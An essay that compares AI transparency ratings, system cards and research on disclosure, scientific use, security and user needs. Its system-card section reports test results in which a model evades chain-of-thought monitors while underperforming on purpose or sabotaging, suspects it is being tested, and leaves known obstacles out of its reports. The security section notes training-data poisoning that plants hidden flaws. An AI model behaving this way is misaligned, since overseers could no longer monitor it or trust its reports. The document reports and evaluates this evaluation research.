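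OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on data and training, as well as a change log. It covers both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, whose results can differ. For instance, OpenAI found that Astra meets its High threshold for speeding up AI research but Sol does not. TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, separately gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 18 May 2026. Customers can learn from this how recent the model's information is, but not where it came from.

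Most schemes have no tier for models that a company uses only internally, because there is no release to assess. Solaiman's "fully closed" level would fit, but only if outsiders know the model exists. OpenAI's staff used Astra before its launch, under restrictions the company describes in the card, and the public learned about this afterwards. Internal models can already affect outsiders, for example if they write software that the company later sells.

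### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

All these schemes give a model the same result no matter who uses it. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) instead rates a system for a particular user and task. The team, mostly from the American national laboratories Sandia and Los Alamos, wanted to help people trust a system exactly as much as it deserves. They rate five dimensions from level 1 (not addressed) to level 4 (comprehensive), and a system must meet every requirement of a level to reach it.

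They worked through two cases. In one, an analyst who checks compliance with nuclear non-proliferation agreements asks ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, about nuclear science. In the other, a seismologist uses PhaseNet, a small neural network that finds the arrival of earthquake waves in sensor recordings.

| Dimension | ChatGPT with GPT-4 | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
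| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT was assigned the lowest transparency level because users cannot access its weights. It can explain its answers when asked, which counts towards level 2, but this was not enough without access to the weights. Steinmetz and colleagues note that such explanations often do not match the process that produced the answer. PhaseNet reached level 2 because expert users can examine its weights and training process and get a rough idea of how it works by experimenting.

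GPT-6 Astra would get level 1 for the same reason as GPT-4, and Olmo 3 could plausibly reach level 2. Unlike the disclosure indexes, the scheme defines transparency as a user's ability to understand and predict a system, so it includes explainability. If OpenAI published a complete list of Astra's data sources, the model would stay at level 1, because the scheme counts known data sources under safety and security.

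The requirement for weights doesn't suit the nuclear example well, because an analyst is unlikely to inspect billions of numbers and would benefit only if researchers did so and published their findings. The higher levels suit the analyst better, since level 4 requires tests of whether users understand the system. Steinmetz and colleagues accept that some of their criteria are subjective and that most systems cannot reach level 4.

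### System cards as evidence of behaviour

OpenAI discloses far more about how Astra behaves than about how it was made. Astra is the first of its models that it has rated Critical for hacking, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Many of the other results are favourable. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in a web page or document, up from 96.23%. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave models a difficult or impossible task to see whether they would go beyond the target they were authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

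OpenAI also published unfavorable results about Astra. The model is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, and less likely to write incriminating things there. It could evade the monitors when testers told it to do badly on purpose, and sometimes while carrying out sabotage tasks. In the Transparency Index, publishing a bad result earns the same point as a good one, so the scoring gives companies no reason to leave bad results out.

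Companies include different information in their system cards. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of that model's preview card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the card "a light read" and says it omits much that Anthropic includes in its cards. An index based only on whether a developer published its risk tests would treat OpenAI and Anthropic alike.

#### Who can repeat the tests

Outsiders can repeat only some of these tests. HealthBench is public, and Artificial Analysis runs it on other companies' models. Independent results are useful there because OpenAI had to correct its own HealthBench scores. But the tests of how Astra handles sensitive requests use difficult conversations drawn from real use, and the coding simulation uses OpenAI's own tasks. Publishing those conversations or tasks could expose users' messages or company secrets.

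OpenAI also lets some outside organisations test its models. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, worked with OpenAI on the tests for hidden instructions. The GPT-6.2 card includes misbehaviour found by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. These checks are more convincing than OpenAI's own, especially when the results are unfavourable. They still cover only what the outside organisation had the access and time to test, on the version it received.

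#### Tests and ordinary use

OpenAI warns against treating its scores as rates of failure in everyday use. It built many of the safety tests from cases that earlier models had handled badly, and ran most of them without ChatGPT's extra safeguards. A user with an ordinary question is therefore much less likely to get a harmful answer than the model is to fail one of these tests.

The results can also be too favourable, because models increasingly suspect that they are in a test. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. The figure does not show that this suspicion improved the model's behaviour. But a model may behave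 better when it suspects a test, so good behaviour in those tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

The problem is difficult to measure. OpenAI counts cases in which a model writes in its chain of thought about how someone will grade or monitor it, which the company calls "metagaming". In a revision of 9 September, OpenAI gave more prominence to the fact that it measures only what the model writes. The count misses any suspicions the model doesn't write down, and OpenAI's own results suggest that Astra is getting better at leaving things out.

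Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI is losing ground if alignment tests are getting more misleading and the tasks harder, because GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most of the tests. That is a reasonable worry, though the scores alone cannot confirm it. Comparisons between tests and real use would be better evidence, and OpenAI's coding simulation is a step toward them because it starts from tasks that people had actually given a model. OpenAI now states in the Astra card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

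Tests can reveal some behaviour even when a model may recognise that it is being tested. For example, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A company that plans to have a model work unsupervised for a day would want to know this before buying, but a tier or a total score would not show it.

### Why developers withhold information

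OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, cited competition and the safety implications of large models as reasons for withholding details about the model. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason, but that he expected that to change. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought from users. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to use the chain of thought for monitoring.

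Copying has since become a more prominent concern. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI strengthened its protection against unauthorised distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output. Mowshowitz, often a critic of the company, approved of the change. Raw reasoning is particularly useful for distillation because it contains the steps to an answer as well as the answer. Google and Anthropic gave similar reasons for their gaps in the 2025 index, citing security and competition.

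These reasons are much stronger for some items than for others. OpenAI encrypts its copies of Astra's weights and restricts access to them, which is sensible for a model that can break into well-protected systems. If anyone could download the weights, they could remove the safeguards, and nobody could take the model back. The argument about distillation justifies hiding raw reasoning, although OpenAI loses a point from Artificial Analysis for doing so. Neither argument justifies withholding the number of training tokens, because a hacker couldn't use it and nobody can distil a model from it.

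Competition is the only one of these reasons that plausibly applies to the size of the training data or the amount of compute, because a rival could use those figures to plan its own training run. Wan and colleagues point to more open companies in the same market, but OpenAI could answer that a company like Writer has fewer secrets worth copying. The Allen Institute is a non-profit and Nvidia earns its money from chips, so their openness also doesn't show that disclosure would do OpenAI little harm.

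Developers could avoid much of this conflict by giving sensitive figures to regulators or auditors in confidence, as the EU's Code of Practice allows. They could also publish rougher figures, such as a range for the number of tokens. However, confidential disclosure would not improve a model's public tier, so the tiers give companies no incentive to do it.

Another reason for withholding details about training data, which companies seldom volunteer, is the risk of copyright lawsuits. Lawsuits are costly for developers, but writers and photographers have a legitimate interest in finding out whether their work is in the data, so this is a weaker excuse for silence than the risk of helping hackers. It may also be the best explanation for the shorter account of Astra's data. OpenAI named three kinds of source in June and none in September, and the June list was too general to help competitors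 or hackers.

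## Whether a higher tier gives people what they need

A linguist, a bank's security team, someone asking a chatbot about a rash and a novelist who suspects that a developer trained a model on her books all need different information. Four papers from 2026 examine such needs separately, so it is possible to check whether a model in a higher tier serves each group better.

### Scientists

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) starts with what a researcher wants to conclude and works back to the information the conclusion requires. It uses "closed model" to mean a product that takes in text and returns text by a hidden procedure.

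| What the researcher wants to conclude | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| some system has done this at least once | enough | enough |
| a solution that the model proposed is correct | enough, if someone can check the solution | enough, on the same condition |
| how well a model performs | only if its version is fixed | enough |
| one model performs better than another | only if researchers can also separate each model from the product around it | enough |
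| why a model behaves as it does, judging from its behaviour | only if the developer also supplies missing information, such as probabilities | enough |
| why it behaves as it does, judging from its internals | not enough | sometimes enough |

The conditions in the middle column are hard to meet. Developers change models without changing their names. In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had a March and a June version, and scores on a test of recognising prime numbers varied by as much as 60% between versions. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them. A product may also contain hidden instructions, a search engine or a calculator, and a good arithmetic score may be due to the calculator. Most closed products return only the generated text, without the probabilities of the alternatives.

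A mathematician who asks a closed model for a proof doesn't have these problems, because she can check each step, and a correct proof stays correct even if the model can't produce it again later.

A linguist who wants to know whether a model understands the physical world needs the weights. In an example from Michaelov and colleagues, a camper who forgot her pillow fills an old sweater with something. Leaves would be an odd choice but would work, while water would not. Suppose the model gives "clothes" a probability of 30%, "leaves" 0.5% and "water" 0.01%. A closed model would usually write "clothes". With the weights, the linguist can see that the model gives "leaves" 50 times the probability of "water". She could ask a closed model which word makes more sense, but that would also test its skill at answering questions about sentences, and larger and more heavily fine-tuned models are better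 at that.

Other questions about a model require its training data. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly, but 400 of the questions were in its training data. If it got 380 of those 400 right, it got 420 of the other 600 right, so its score on new questions is 70%, not 80%. A researcher with the weights but not the data would not know which 400 questions to exclude.

Michaelov and colleagues accept that closed models are sometimes the right choice, as in a study of how ChatGPT affects its users. They are less sympathetic to researchers who choose closed models for convenience, since hosting services offer open-weight models at low cost, and publicly funded facilities in the US and Europe give free access to the internals of some of these models. Their framework is convincing about comparisons and explanations, but it may undervalue ordinary tests of closed products.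 A company choosing a supplier can learn something from a careful test run a month earlier, even if nobody can repeat the test a year later.

Most of this research depends mainly on whether the weights are available. A scientist therefore learns more from Solaiman's levels or the G7's labels than from a total disclosure score, but has to check separately for data and checkpoints if the research question requires them.

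### The public and rights holders

Shen and colleagues split their two levels of data transparency, description and access, into five:

| Level | What the developer provides | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | description of the data, such as its sources, filtering and any personal information | Does this product use personal data at all? |
| 1b | description of the supply chain, such as licences, vendors and workers' pay | Did the developer pay the people who labelled the data fairly? |
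| 2a | an answer on whether a particular document is in the data | Is my novel in it? |
| 2b | part of the data | Does it represent people like me? |
| 2c | all of the data | The same, without having to trust the developer's sample |

They identify three fallacies in disclosure laws. They do not oppose disclosure, and two of them, Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, helped create the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

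#### The wrong information

The first fallacy is to require information that cannot achieve the law's aim. A novelist who wants to protect her copyright needs to know whether her book is in the training data. That requires Level 2a transparency, but California's AB 2013 and the EU's public summary provide only Level 1.

The documents that companies published under AB 2013 support this argument. Google admits, in a brief statement covering all its generative AI services, that its datasets may include copyrighted material. The novelist learns from this that her book might be in the data, which she could have guessed. OpenAI lists broad types of source, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Anthropic gives the most detail, but Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three documents is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

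In the law's defence, part of its aim was more modest. A committee of the California legislature argued that people could not make informed purchases without knowing what data went into AI products. Shen and colleagues themselves say that Level 1a is enough for someone who wants to avoid products trained on personal data, provided the developer gives a clear answer. Level 2a also has weaknesses, because a search for exact text misses paraphrases and translations, and models can reproduce passages that never appeared word for word in their training data. A search would still find plain copies, so the argument holds for copyright but is weaker for consumer information.

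#### Weak enforcement

The second fallacy is assuming that companies will disclose accurately because a law requires it. Shen and colleagues point to American food labels, a common model for AI disclosure. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. From 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

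Training data is harder to check than the contents of vitamins because outsiders usually can't tell from a model's answers whether a summary of its data is complete. AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty, under California's general law on unfair competition, is at most $2,500 per violation. A developer may prefer that risk to publishing an admission that could help someone sue it over copyright.

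Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published documents under AB 2013 despite its weak penalties, but the documents are vague, much as one would expect from companies that fear lawsuits more than regulators. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech.

AB 2013 does not show that disclosure laws cannot work. A false statement exposes a company to risks that silence does not, because former employees, competitors and plaintiffs can use the statement against it. Enforcement is also easier under the EU's AI Act, since the Commission can demand documents and impose large fines.

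#### Information that changes nothing

The third fallacy is to expect accurate information to change companies' behaviour by itself. People have to understand the information and have an alternative to choose, and companies have to respond by improving their practices. Shen and colleagues doubt that this will happen. Borrowers in the US face as many as 50 different disclosure forms for a federal home loan. After a new rule on sesame labels, food companies reported sesame more often, because they were less likely to be penalised for listing it unnecessarily than for leaving it out. AI developers could similarly declare that any of their datasets may contain copyrighted work, and Google's wording already comes close to this. If every model that writes well learned from copyrighted text, a customer who objects has no alternative to choose.

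Most people do not have to read a disclosure for it to work. Few customers read a company's accounts, but banks and journalists do. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for such intermediaries, in a standard format and with one clear aim. Tiers could help by making long documents comparable, as long as the scale separates the levels that matter. The Artificial Analysis index gives its top mark for data access only to developers that share all their data, so a novelist can rely on that mark. She can't rely on an "open" grade for data in the European index, which a developer can also get by describing its data.

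### Security

Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, find four weaknesses in the comparison between open models and open-source software. People often use this comparison to argue that open models are safer because if many people can inspect something, someone will find its flaws.

Anyone can rebuild a program from its source code and check that the result matches what the developer distributed. Retraining a language model costs far more and would almost certainly produce different weights, even with the same data and code. Programmers can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines, but the cheap ways of repairing a model are unreliable. People who run software have a reason to install repairs because its flaws mostly harm them, but someone who uses a flawed model to harm others has no such reason. Reviewers can also work out what a program does by reading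 it, which they cannot yet do with a model's billions of weights.

Zingg and colleagues then look at each part of a release separately:

| Part | How disclosure helps defenders | How it helps attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | they can scan the model for flaws and be sure that the model they tested is the one they use | they can design stronger attacks, remove safeguards cheaply and keep using a version that the developer has withdrawn |
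| Data | they can search it for test questions and unsuitable material | they can see where safety training is thin |
| Pipeline (code and methods) | they can review the code and trace who is responsible for a faulty component | they can learn how the developer filters data and design material that gets through |

Hidden flaws are a problem for defenders even when the developer publishes everything. A few malicious training documents can be enough to plant one, and inspectors are unlikely to find them among trillions of tokens. Inspectors who do find the documents may not be able to tell whether the developer or an outsider put them there.

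Users of a fully open model also have to trust that the weights came from the published data and code. Researchers are working on ways to prove this, such as attested training, in which secure hardware signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. Users then have to trust the maker of the hardware instead of the developer. So far, attested training has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning.

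Zingg and colleagues think that openness currently favours attackers in cases of misuse, because a developer cannot recall a released model or easily fix it. This is plausible, but they do not measure how much risk openness adds, and they call for research that would. They also acknowledge that attacks on closed models often succeed, and that developers learned much of what they know about protecting closed models from research on open-weight ones.

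They recommend no single level of transparency because the best choice depends on who will use the model and how. They suggest that open weights with closed data and code may be best for customers who want to run and adapt a model themselves, and that a closed model may be safer for people with little technical knowledge. A country that audits every model could require full openness or have its auditors inspect closed models in confidence.

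The second recommendation is the least convincing. People who can't inspect a model may still benefit when others do, for instance when a researcher finds test questions in the training data and corrects an inflated score. Security also includes continued access to a model, as well as safety from attack. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 through export controls. A hospital that had built its systems on downloaded weights would not have had to worry about losing its model this way.

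### Users, builders and policymakers

Most chatbot users will never look at the model's weights or training data. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end-users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers between October 2025 and April 2026. They also held a focus group with 20 end-users.

Survey participants rated the importance of 13 features, such as source citations, privacy policies and independent audits, and reported whether an AI tool they used had each one. The team converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of participants who said the feature was available. For end-users, importance averaged 82 and availability 47, a gap of 35 points.

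| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practices reflect their needs "very well" | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Average gap, in points (the paper's figures vary slightly) | 35–36 | 17–19 | 22–23 |
| Gap for indicators of the model's confidence | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Know of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Know of system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

End-users, policymakers and builders all cared most about accurate answers and the protection of their data. End-users gave more weight to citations than the other groups did, and policymakers gave more to training data information and audits. Builders were more likely than end-users to want to understand how a system works. Confidence indicators, training data information and system prompts had some of the largest gaps in every group.

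People's priorities also changed with the task. Only 12% of end-users put limits on use among their three most useful features for an everyday question, but 44% did for a health question. That seems sensible, since someone with chest pain needs to know when to stop asking a chatbot and call a doctor.

The gaps measure what people noticed, which may differ from what companies published. Of the 400 participants, 121 did not know whether their tool had been audited, and the calculation leaves such answers out. Builders may report smaller gaps partly because they know where to look. The team also recruited most policymakers through personal contacts, and only 12 participants lived in low- and lower-middle-income countries. The survey is therefore better evidence that end-users feel poorly served than of how much companies withhold.

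Even so, most end-users had never heard of the documents that earn developers much of their credit in disclosure schemes. The 2022 education index had already argued that parents need plainer explanations than engineers, and this survey suggests that the problem is wider. Neither the Model Openness Framework nor the Artificial Analysis index covers citations or confidence indicators, so a developer could reach the top of both with a chatbot that never shows a source, while a closed chatbot with good citations and clear warnings would stay near the bottom. Smith and colleagues want companies to keep publishing system cards and to offer the same information in forms that more people can find and understand.

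### Whether ratings change what people do

A rating could still help people indirectly if it pushed developers to disclose more or led buyers to choose more transparent models. The best evidence about developers is the new information that companies published for the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues report that companies also set up internal reporting processes. But without a comparison group, we can't tell what the companies would have published anyway, and some withheld the same facts a year later. The index may have had a more lasting effect through legislation. Wan and colleagues, who are assessing their own work, report that the 2023 edition influenced the AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress.

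There is even less evidence about buyers. Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing the choices of buyers who were shown a model's tier with those of buyers who were not. In the closest experiment, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024, *What's documented in AI?*) wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had little or no documentation. They compared downloads of these models in the three weeks before and after with downloads of 92 similar models that they left unchanged.

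Downloads rose by 29% for the 16 models to which Liang and colleagues added cards in the week of 14 November 2022. For the 26 models that got cards a week earlier, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group. They suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect on the 26, but the holiday fell within three weeks of both dates. The result is encouraging at best, and it concerns documentation in general. A person may download a model because its card explains how to run it.

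*Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of 66,909 models on Hugging Face, found that documentation distinguished popular models from unpopular ones more consistently than any other kind of feature. But the strongest predictors included the length of the documentation and the number of code examples, and developers may write more about models that are already popular.

People have increasingly chosen models without public training data, even when models with it were available. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, examined 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. The share that went to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. This suggests that many people would not give up a better model for a more transparent one, though it does not prove that they stopped caring about transparency, since developers were also releasing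 more capable models without their data during those years.

Price and convenience seem to matter more than documentation. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, between May and September 2025, even though they cost around six times as much as open ones on average. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) attributes this to reliability, integration and the difficulty of switching. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories had 23% of the traffic, which the paper links to growing differences in price and performance. Neither explanation involves documentation, though the two figures cover different sets of models and OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all users.

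Some people choose a model because it is open. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit community for people who run models themselves, found that members wanted control, privacy and freedom from restrictions. Downloadable weights can provide all three, even if the developer publishes nothing about its data.

Business buyers may be an exception, since companies that sell mainly to businesses disclose more. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, the share of builders who put at least one matter such as training data or audits in their top three rose from 56% for an everyday question to 77% when they imagined choosing between models. These were only stated preferences, and no purchase depended on them.

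### Whether one ranking can serve every purpose

A single ranking cannot serve all these purposes. A linguist who wants to measure word probabilities can use DeepSeek-R1 but not Palmyra X5, whose weights are closed. A bank that has to report the energy behind its software would prefer Palmyra X5, because Writer disclosed its energy use. Any ranking has to put one of these models above the other, so it will mislead either the linguist or the bank, depending on how many points it gives each item.

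A model that ranks first on every item in a disclosure index can still be the wrong one for a particular purpose. Olmo 3's developer released almost everything, which would suit both a linguist and a novelist searching the training data for her books. But anyone can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so the same kind of release would be a poor choice for a model that could help someone attack a power grid. Public training data also does not give sources or warnings to a person who asks a chatbot about chest pain.

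People also disagree about what openness is for. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where participants from several sectors differed on whether openness is a goal in itself or a means to other goals, and on whether it should be mandatory or depend on the circumstances. More accurate scoring would not settle these disagreements, but separate ratings for separate purposes would at least let people with different goals use the same evidence. For example, a rights holder could look up the level of data access without accepting anyone else's view of how much it should matter compared with energy use or open weights.
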